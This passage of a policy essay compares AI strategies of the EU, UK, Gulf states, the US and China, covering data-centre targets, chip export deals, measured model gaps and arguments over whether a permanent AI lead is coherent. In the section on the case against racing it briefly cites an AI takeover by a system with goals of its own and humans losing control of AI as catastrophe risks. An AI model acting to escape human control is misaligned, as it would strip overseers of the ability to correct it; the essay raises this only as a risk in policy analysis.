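Public bodies would have to judge the risk of each use and choose a matching level. A defence ministry would presumably need a higher level than a public library. The act would also create "Frontier AI Priority Projects" and require member states to write national strategies, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). The act cannot become law until the Parliament and the member states agree on it.

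The four levels are more exact than anything American officials have written about dominance. But they apply to one service at a time, and the Commission has not said what share of services must reach the top level for Europe as a whole to be sovereign. Like Chinese self-reliance, sovereignty would also have to be maintained, because European providers would need to keep pace with American ones.

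Pursuing sovereignty can also hinder adoption. If an American model reads scans more accurately than the best European one, a hospital that buys it helps Europe catch up in using AI but deepens Europe's dependence on American technology. Buying the European model would reduce that dependence, but it would also slow Europe's progress in using AI, and the hospital may miss some tumours. China faced the same choice over Nvidia's chips and held back imports. The Commission promises to avoid "isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling", so it is counting on European products becoming good enough for people to choose them, with some help from public buyers.

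The Commission estimates that Europe needs another €120 billion for chips, about €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for its other cloud and AI programmes, including the AI factories and gigafactories. It expects private investors to provide most of the money for data centres. They may well get a better return from an American cloud company with customers already waiting than from a European newcomer.

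Sovereignty has not fully replaced leadership as an EU goal. The same document refers to "staying ahead in critical technologies" and says the EU should "reclaim its place in the global race for geoeconomic power". It also calls for progress towards "a full European technology stack", meaning European products at every layer from chips to software. A full stack would be much more than a backup. It would resemble the one the United States is trying to export, and the Commission also wants to promote European technology abroad. As Europe builds more of this stack, it will become harder to distinguish a plan for independence from a plan to compete for first place.

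### Britain's stake in the frontier

British governments have made grander claims than the Commission, though they have had less money. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". The ministers who introduced it wrote that the country was already one, so they were setting a goal they thought Britain had reached, as Trump did when he promised to "sustain" American dominance.

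The term "superpower" comes from the Cold War, when there were two. British ministers usually place the UK third in AI, behind the United States and China, so the claim depends on whether there can be a third superpower. The strategy set a ten-year timeline, ending in 2031, but no test for superpower status. Much of it dealt with topics such as skills, investment, regulation and the use of AI by ordinary businesses.

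The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is more practical. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for Keir Starmer's Labour government, and it makes 50 recommendations. Starmer introduced it by saying that Britain had to act "to win the global race", language as direct as the US government's. The plan has a narrower aim, which is for the UK to develop AI itself as well as use AI developed elsewhere.

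A taker uses models built by others on terms they set, while a maker has companies that the rest of the world needs at some stage of the AI supply chain, from chips to finished products. If AI becomes as valuable as its developers expect, makers will get more of the income and have more say over how people use it. Several countries can be makers at once, so this is a less exclusive goal than being first.

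It is hard to say when a country counts as a maker. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, began in London and still has its headquarters there, but an American company has owned it since 2014. Britain was a maker long before the plan if the test is where the researchers work, but DeepMind adds little to its claim if a maker has to own the models and be able to decide to withdraw them.

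Clifford proposed a new government unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. It can invest in promising companies and help them with computing power, data and recruitment. The government has set aside up to £500 million for it. That is a small fraction of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI, so the unit can't fund a British rival to the largest American laboratories, but it can back young companies in areas where Britain is strong.

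"Sovereign" therefore means different things to the European Commission and the British government. The Commission would like a European alternative at every layer of the stack. The British unit looks for a few areas where others would depend on Britain, on the theory that a country can rely on foreigners more safely if they also rely on it. Meanwhile, the British government has continued to welcome American companies that want to build data centres in the UK.

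The plan's clearest target is to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for British researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030. Britain was starting from a small base, and the target, like the EU's figures, is not set relative to other countries.

In January 2026 the UK government published a progress report on the plan's first year and counted most of the recommendations as done. This count is a fair way to check whether officials are doing what they promised, but it doesn't measure whether Britain is winning the AI race.

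### What each would count as failure

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | No opponent; the US and China as yardsticks, foreign suppliers as a risk | No opponent; the US and China as the countries ahead |
| Level | Figures for computing, investment and adoption; none for leadership or sovereignty | A figure for public computing; none for "superpower" or "maker" |
| Date | Mostly 2030 to 2035 | 2030 for computing, 2031 for the ten-year strategy |
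| End of the race | None | None |

The EU and the UK also speak of a race, but their plans make more sense as attempts to avoid particular kinds of loss than as attempts to win. The EU's gigafactories would not match a single large American company, and Britain's sovereign AI fund is smaller still.

For the EU, the worst outcome is to depend on technology that another government can cut off. The Commission warns of "a structural erosion" of Europe's industrial and technological base, which would be slow. Its sovereignty measures guard against a failure that could happen within hours, such as a foreign government ordering a shutdown of software in European hospitals. A high world ranking would be neither necessary nor sufficient to protect Europe from this.

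Britain's plan focuses more on staying competitive, and its failure would be harder to notice. If foreign buyers acquired the country's most promising AI companies one by one, British hospitals would keep using the same software, and the researchers might stay in the same offices. But Britain would have become a taker of AI rather than a maker, and the government might not be able to say when that had happened until years later.

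## What the Gulf states say they want

The Gulf states have energy, land and very large state investment funds, and they offer the leading AI companies a place to run their systems, whereas Britain wants to own something those companies need. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar published their national AI strategies between 2017 and 2020, before they offered to host AI companies' systems. At that time, they hoped to gain mainly from data, trained workers and better public services.

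### Ranks, amounts and dates

The UAE launched its AI strategy in October 2017. One of its aims, according to the web page *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, is to make the country "the first in the field of AI investments in various sectors". The UAE Government's longer *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* gives two versions of the main goal. In the foreword, Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, writes of becoming "one of the leading nations in AI by 2031", while in the executive summary the goal is "to become the world leader in AI by 2031".

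Several countries could reach the first goal, but only one could reach the second. China's goal for 2030 became ambiguous in translation, whereas the UAE published both versions of its goal in the same English text. The UAE probably intended the more modest version, because a later passage rules out "leadership across all technologies and sectors" and picks out areas such as energy, transport and tourism. The rivals the government names are mostly cities competing for AI talent, including Boston, London, Beijing and Toronto.

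The strategy also promises up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra growth. Officials reached this figure by assuming that every industry would automate everything that existing technology allowed, so it is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The accounting firm PwC had used a different method to estimate a gain of 353 billion dirhams by 2030, and the officials admitted that the similarity was "almost a coincidence".

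Saudi Arabia's strategy has more numbers. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) wants the kingdom to be the place "where the best of Data & AI is made reality", which is a slogan nobody could test. But SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) also sets targets for 2030:

- a place among the top 10 countries for open data and the top 20 for AI research papers;
- about 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts in data and AI;
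- basic training in the subject for about 40% of the workforce;
- 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment, of which 30 billion would come from abroad;
- about 300 start-ups.

At the launch, the government also said it wanted to be among the top 15 nations in AI by 2030, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. The strategy itself does not include that rank. In 2026 the Saudi communications ministry announced that the World Bank had placed the kingdom in the top 10 for private AI investment (MCIT's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026)). None of the 2020 ranks uses that measure, so the World Bank ranking is only a rough sign of progress towards them.

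Under SDAIA's phased plan, Saudi Arabia would meet its own needs by 2025, build an advantage in a few niches by 2030, and then, in a last phase with no end date, become "one of the leading economies utilizing and exporting Data & AI".

Qatar's goal is the hardest to measure. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) wrote a blueprint that the transport and communications minister adopted as the national strategy, according to the institute's parent, Hamad Bin Khalifa University (2019). QCRI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar* (2019) sets out a vision of AI so widespread that "everyone looks up to Qatar as a role model". It proposes that the country produce world-class AI applications in areas of national interest and be an "efficient consumer" of AI everywhere else.

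QCRI makes an unusually direct case for a small country joining the AI race. Its researchers expected AI businesses to follow a "winner takes all" pattern and argued that staying out would hurt Qatar's plans to depend less on oil and gas. They noted that most Qatari citizens outside the security forces had office jobs, many of which AI could take over. On this reasoning, Qatar has to compete to avoid a loss, much as the European Union does, and it could succeed without overtaking anyone.

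| | Ranks | Amounts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | "The world leader", or "one of the leading nations"; first in AI investment | Up to 335 billion dirhams of extra growth | 2031 for leadership |
| Saudi Arabia | Top 15 in AI, top 10 in open data, top 20 in research papers | 75 billion riyals, 20,000 specialists and experts, 300 start-ups | 2030 |
| Qatar | "Role model" | None in the vision | None in the vision |

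The Saudi target ranks are positional goals, but loose ones, because fifteen countries can be in a top 15. They also leave a lot of choice about which index to use.

### From data to data centres

In these strategies, officials in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia compared data to oil, and neither government set a target for computing power. Both governments now want to be leading suppliers of computing power. They state their targets in gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

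The UAE's main project is a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati and American presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the work. The first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

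Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in the same month. Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026).

| Project | Planned | Built by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 0.2 GW, not yet in service |
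| G42's data centre in Ajman, UAE | 0.1 GW | Nearly ready |
| Humain, all sites | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | No separate figure; all Saudi data centres together had 0.47 GW in early 2026 |
| Humain and DataVolt's campus at Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | Work begun on the first 0.1 GW |

The 0.2 GW in Abu Dhabi, 4% of the planned campus, is in two buildings. By early December G42's data-centre subsidiary had finished both and was starting to commission the equipment, so neither was running yet, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that the same developer is about to deliver the Ajman site.

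Saudi Arabia is further from its goals. Its data-centre capacity grew sevenfold between 2021 and early 2026, but Humain alone would need about four times the early-2026 national total to meet its 2030 target. Data-centre construction at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, started only around September 2026 (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). Later that month, Humain chose a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW data-centre campus (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026)).

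The cost shows how far ambitions have grown since 2020. Saudi Arabia's investment target for the decade was $20 billion, less than the cost of Stargate UAE. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, Humain would need about $57 billion to reach 1.9 GW and $180 billion to reach 6 GW. The Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely on it less, so Humain is trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund from other investors and plans to list its shares by 2029. One adviser Hancock quotes pointed out that those shareholders would be buying into a company that had yet to pay most of its building costs.

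Electricity is a constraint even in the Gulf. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### Chips on American terms

Data centres need advanced chips, and the ones Gulf companies want are American, so the American government can decide how much of each Gulf target is met. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia would add as much as 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 27,000 chips, with the first deliveries planned for late 2026 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). At that ratio, the Abu Dhabi campus would need about 1.6 million chips, roughly three times as many as the European Union wants for all five of its gigafactories.

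The United States has used its control over chip exports to get concessions. In return for Nvidia chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE made this agreement in May 2025, before any large shipment arrived. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for each of G42 and Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. That many chips would fill only about 0.1 GW of data-centre capacity.

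In January 2026 Qatar and the UAE also joined Pax Silica, a group of countries that the US State Department had brought together a month earlier to secure the supply chain for chips and AI. Membership marked them as partners but did not exempt them from the licensing system.

The UAE got that relief in July. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved it into A:5, a category of trusted export partners, and that it became the first Arab country in the group. The Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, no longer need a licence for AI chips. American companies operating in the country are also exempt, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

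G42's exemption lasts only until 2027 unless the company changes its structure, and its executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that outside capital and "a possible American majority" are how Gulf companies keep their access to chips. Saudi Arabia does not have A:5 status, and Soliman thinks Humain is seeking foreign investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. If he is right, the UAE may have to give up control of its national AI company to become an AI power.

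American politics is another risk. The July rule commits the US government to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, says Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks. A later administration could agree with her and tighten the rule again long before the campus is finished.

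### What the war with Iran changed

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE. The video included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was also a target.

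Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans as a result. Four of them expected a network of data centres around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, and interceptors against drones and missiles. They had also discussed putting the most sensitive systems, such as military ones, inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some extra protection.

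Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and Humain has also said its timetable has not changed. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi support G42's statement about the first phase, but they are weaker evidence about the other 4.8 GW, the part the sources expected to move.

The war also brought the UAE closer to Washington. When the Commerce Department eased its export rules in July, it cited the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests" during the strikes on Iran. The alliance had helped make Emirati data centres a target, but it also made chips for them easier to obtain. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens, since customers worried about missiles can rent computing power in Norway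 or Texas instead.

### What a host can win

In Humain's plan with Nvidia, 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Saudi Arabia will supply the building and the power, while one American company supplies the chips and another uses them. If that customer trains an important new model there, most people would credit the United States.

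Hosting therefore offers benefits other than winning in the sense of building the best AI. The first is income. Both countries want to rely less on oil income, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible export business for the UAE. Hosts may also get better access to AI for their own people. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Humain tries to gain a third benefit, local industry, by investing only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or to employ staff in the kingdom.

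All of these are absolute goals, and a government could put a figure on each. They also differ from the goals in the older strategies. The UAE had wanted to progress from adopting AI to "building and exporting it", but a country can export computing power by renting it out, without building any AI. The UAE has not given up on building AI, since Emirati researchers make their own models, such as Falcon. But most of the money is now going into computing capacity that others will use.

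Hosting also gives a state some influence, though less than one might expect from the number of gigawatts. A government could threaten to cut the power to a foreign company's data centre, and a cutoff would hurt the company badly for some months. But it could probably do this only once, because no other customer would trust it afterwards. A data centre soon loses its value without new chips, so the host depends on its supplier for as long as it stays in the business, and the United States can refuse it the next generation of chips at any time.

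These plans do not require the race between the United States and China to end. The targets for 2030, 2031 and 2034 would mean the same whoever was ahead, and in some ways the race helps the Gulf states reach them. American companies want far more computing power than they can quickly build at home. American officials also want other countries to build on American technology, which gives them a reason to supply the Gulf with chips. A promise to cut ties with China would have given the Gulf states no leverage in the negotiations if there had been no Chinese alternative.

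An end to the race could even be awkward for a Gulf state that hosts data centers. If the two powers agreed to limit the size of AI systems, some of the planned data halls might stand empty. If the United States won so clearly that it no longer feared Chinese influence in the Gulf, it would have less reason to offer good terms. But in either case hospitals, banks and film studios would still need computing power, and a Gulf state friendly with everyone could sell it to Chinese companies too. How much the Gulf states need the race depends on how much of the demand comes from ordinary customers, which is hard to know because most of the capacity has not been built yet.

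## Whether a permanent lead is a coherent goal

The Gulf states can meet their data centre targets whichever country leads in AI. American presidents have set the harder goal of leading and staying ahead. Critics call this goal incoherent, meaning that nobody could say what achieving it would involve. Their best-known objection is that the race has no finish line, but a stronger one is that nobody has said how large the lead should be.

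### What a lead is made of

Which country leads depends on what is compared. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists a dozen possibilities, including scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), cyber defence, robotics and consumer adoption. Different countries could lead on different measures.

The goal of leading in AI also has to specify how large the lead should be and how long it should last. An American company could release the best model in September and lose first place to a Chinese one in October. A country that wants a permanent lead therefore has to keep working to maintain it.

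A country that leads on benchmarks still needs minerals, factories and engineers to build drones, and an army that knows how to use them. Bauschard argues that a difference in capability matters when it "changes what one side can do to the other". If Chinese systems could attack American infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor repair the damage, China would have a serious advantage, regardless of benchmark rankings.

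### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models depend heavily on the measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, and CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, both count the months Chinese models take to catch up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes percentages from Stanford University's AI Index and from Bloomberg Intelligence. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reports the gap in points on its own index.

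| Who measured | When | How far behind the Chinese models were |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Autumn 2026 | About 3%, down from 9% in May |
| Artificial Analysis, old tests | October 2026 | 3 points (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Artificial Analysis, new tests | Late October 2026 | 12 points (the same model) |

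The figures for March and April can both be right, even though 2.7% sounds like a near tie and eight months is a long time in AI, because a gap can be several months and a few per cent at once. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in late 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, a difference of about 6%. A percentage difference in index scores is also a poor guide to ability, because it depends on where the index's designers put zero.

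A country can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. If AI began to improve twice as fast, a four-month lag would equal about 16 points.

Who leads also depends on the task. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the British and American governments' testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated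 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. These results would have worried an official who wanted the lead in order to sell coding tools more than one who wanted it for cyber defence.

In October, new tests changed the ranking although the models stayed the same. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 55 and ranked fourth on the old index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Franzen (2026) noted in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that this put it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Days later, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests and kept more of the questions or answers private, and Kimi scored 46 to Astra's 57. The new tests are probably the better guide, because a model can do well on public questions by having seen them in training. Kimi still came first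 on one of the nine tests.

Chinese models do better when measured by use. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many companies' models, over 30 days to early October, handling about 85 trillion tokens. OpenRouter is only one platform, but a White House adviser once suggested counting tokens. Each country leads on some inputs to AI. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that American private investment was 23 times China's, while China was installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate.

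The choice of measure would matter a great deal if governments acted on it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose September 2026 essay Bauschard criticises, argued that AI development in democracies can slow only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. That would allow about eight months for safety work on CAISI's April figure, two or three months on the estimate of Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University dean quoted in China Daily, and no time on July's front-end coding test.

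The gap may also widen again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### A lead that could end the race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race needs a clearly defined goal state. It says "there is no GDP race" because economies can grow indefinitely. The only goal state it identifies for AI is a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom introduced that term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and defined it as enough of an advantage "to achieve complete world domination". A country with that much power could stop its rivals from ever catching up, so its lead might be permanent.

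The argument that the first superintelligence would provide such power starts with AI research. AI that could do the work of AI researchers would build better AI, which would do the research even faster. If progress sped up enough, a small head start would become an enormous one. The leader could use its scientific advantage to make new weapons or cripple a rival's military command systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay was reportedly influential in Washington, concluded that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

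A hypothetical case shows why the speed-up matters. Suppose the leader needs six months for its first big improvement, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. It would finish five improvements in under twelve months, before a rival seven months behind had finished its first.

If each improvement instead took 50% longer than the one before, so that the first three took six, nine and thirteen and a half months, the same rival would never be more than one improvement behind. After the rival made its third, the two countries would be level for over a year.

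Arbel and Tokson expect something closer to the second case. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and they think chips, factories and electricity will eventually limit progress in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure, since better algorithms might let AI keep improving without much more data or computing power. But they doubt that any level of AI would defeat anyone just one level below. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the leader has to be far ahead, not just first.

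### Copying, factories and nuclear weapons

Getting far ahead is difficult because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 helped OpenAI's rivals simply by showing that the method worked, so a leader's faster progress may also speed up its followers.

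Rivals can also learn from a model directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. American agencies have accused six companies of training on American models. But Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts don't think distillation alone explains China's progress. Spies could also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies generally rate two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the top level would keep out a determined, well-funded state.

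Western countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because both depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge these cases but reply that AI is easier to copy. However, a country with far fewer chips could run fewer copies of a stolen model, so the leader might keep an advantage in how much work its AI could do even after losing the secret of how to build it. The ease of copying is therefore a stronger objection to a lasting lead in models than to one in computing power.

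Slow adoption is another obstacle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite earlier research on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Even a brilliant drone design has to be manufactured in large numbers, and robots are improving more slowly than software. These delays would give a rival time to catch up, unless superintelligence also made it possible to build factories much faster.

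The leader also could not force a rival to obey, however weak the rival's AI, if the rival could still destroy the leader's cities with nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disarm China, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that hackers could reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to worry that it could, for example by finding submarines and mobile missiles. But the leader would need to be almost certain of finding nearly all of them, and it could not safely test whether it had.

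The United States had a lead of this kind after 1945, when it held a monopoly on the atomic bomb, but lost it after four years. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, so the advantage would have to be decisive immediately. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy piece, answers that getting the bomb first did matter in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second, third or fourth mattered in the Cold War. Being first to superintelligence may therefore matter more if the United States and China are fighting for survival when it arrives.

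### Whether only conquest could end it

Arbel and Tokson write that, short of conquest, "there is no finish line in an AI arms race". They conclude that a country could secure a lasting win in a military AI race only by permanently disabling its competitor, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted.

A race can end without anyone gaining a permanent lead. A race to build AGI would end when somebody built it, even if the winner's advantage lasted only a few months, just as the race to land on the Moon ended without giving the United States control of space. A race may also end because a rival gives up or collapses, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, or because both sides agree to stop.

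The claim is much more convincing about a *permanent* lead. If knowledge keeps spreading, a country can only be sure of staying ahead by preventing others from trying to catch up. American strategies promise a permanent lead but don't propose this, the one means that might guarantee it. Even a country that conquered its rivals would have to keep checking that nobody had started a secret project.

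### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They start with a payoff table that represents the view of those who favour racing. The table below gives one country's payoffs, with the changes they argue for. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
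| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because countries in a hurry take more risks. They describe five kinds of catastrophe, including a takeover by AI with goals of its own, deliberate misuse and war. Making AI do what its developers intend would prevent only the takeover, so the winner could still suffer one of the others years later.

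They lower the 4 to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage. Very fast progress would make such an advantage most likely, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

With the new numbers, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. A government unsure about its rival would therefore still have a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in response that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself, and that it can also use deterrence or agreements with inspections. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. Their case therefore depends less on the payoffs than on whether Washington and Beijing can influence each other.

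### Goals that never end

Governments often pursue goals that have no end point, which is the simplest reply to the objection that the AI race has no finish line. A country that deters its enemies this year has to deter them again next year, and few people would call deterrence incoherent. The same is true of economic competitiveness. Arbel and Tokson themselves think an American lead is "worth having", much like a lead in any other competitive industry.

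A goal with no end point is coherent only if somebody can check along the way whether it is being met. Deterrence meets this condition because a government can tell whether an enemy has attacked this year, even if it can't be sure that deterrence was the reason. The American commission's target of staying two generations ahead in chips also meets it. "Unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance does not, because it doesn't specify how large the lead should be, so officials can't tell when more safety testing or another lost export sale would shrink the lead too much.

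Vagueness can be useful, though. Officials who want to sell chips to China and officials who want to stop the sales can all support "dominance", and a precise definition would force the president to disappoint some of them. A precise definition could also help China, because its leaders would learn how close they could get to the United States before it reacted. But without one, American officials don't know this either, and Chinese leaders may assume the most threatening interpretation of the goal.

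"Race" may also be just a call to effort that implies no final victory, like the "war on poverty". Wang would keep the call to effort without the talk of a race, and prefers to say that the two countries need to "win the AI future". Speeches often use the word "race" loosely, but Trump's order against state AI laws gave winning the race as a reason to free companies from regulation. A slogan used to justify deregulation has to meet a higher standard than one that only encourages engineers to work harder.

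RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that people in national security see a sprint to AGI that will be over in a few years, but that the United States should prepare for an "AI diffusion marathon", a long contest to spread AI through the country. Unlike a real marathon, this contest has no set endpoint, because companies will have to keep adopting new AI for as long as it improves.

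The proposal suggests a goal that is easier to check and harder to lose through copying. A government can count the firms that use AI, as the European Union already does, and a rival that steals a model doesn't take away the skills of the people who have learned to work with it. The proposal is good if AI spreads like electricity. But if a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a country could be far ahead in adopting AI and still lose everything to a rival that gained that advantage first.

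## Whether all the governments could reach their goals at once

A country that measures its success by how many of its own firms use AI can reach its goal without making any other country fail. Several governments have set goals like this, but others aim for a certain rank among countries. In the table below, an empty cell means that a government's main plans contain no answer.

| Government | Rival | What it measures | What counts as won | By when | What the winner gets | Everyone afterwards |
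|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Size of the "AI ecosystem" | The largest; dominance that nobody challenges | | Influence over standards, economic and military benefits | An alliance of countries using American technology |
| China | | Technology; industry output | World-leading overall; 1 trillion yuan for the core industry | 2030 | Growth, better services, stronger defences | |
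| European Union | | Data centres; firms using AI, cloud or big data | Triple the capacity; 75% of firms | 2030 to 2035 | Services that no foreigner can switch off | |
| United Kingdom | | Public computing | Twenty times as much | 2030 | More income from AI and more say over its use | |
| UAE | Cities competing for talent | Rank | "The world leader", or "one of the leading nations" | 2031 | Up to 335 billion dirhams of growth | |
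| Saudi Arabia | | Rank; investment | Top 15; 75 billion riyals | 2030 | AI exports, less need for oil income | |
| Qatar | | | "Role model" | | Less dependence on oil and gas | |

Whether all the governments could reach their goals at once depends mostly on what each counts as winning, as listed in the "What counts as won" column. Some want to rank above others, while some want only more than they have now. The United States is the only one that names a rival country and the only one that describes the world after the race is won, though its description doesn't mention the rival.

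### Two leads on one measure

The simplest conflict arises when two countries both want to lead on the same measure. Let *x* be the American score and *y* the Chinese score, and suppose each country wants a lead of at least *m*. The United States succeeds if *x* ≥ *y* + *m*, and China succeeds if *y* ≥ *x* + *m*. Adding the two conditions gives *x* + *y* ≥ *x* + *y* + 2*m*, or 0 ≥ 2*m*, which is impossible for any positive *m*.

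If *m* is 5 and the United States scores 60, for example, the United States needs China to score 55 or less, while China needs to score 65 or more. Equal progress doesn't help, because adding 100 points to both scores doesn't change the gap. The two countries could take turns, with an American lead in 2027 and a Chinese one in 2030, but not if either wants to stay ahead permanently.

The goals no longer conflict if the countries measure different things. The United States could lead by 5 points on a test of AI models while China led by 5 points on a test of factory robots. The goals also don't conflict if they are absolute. If the United States wants *x* ≥ 50 and China wants *y* ≥ 40, neither goal depends on the other country's score.

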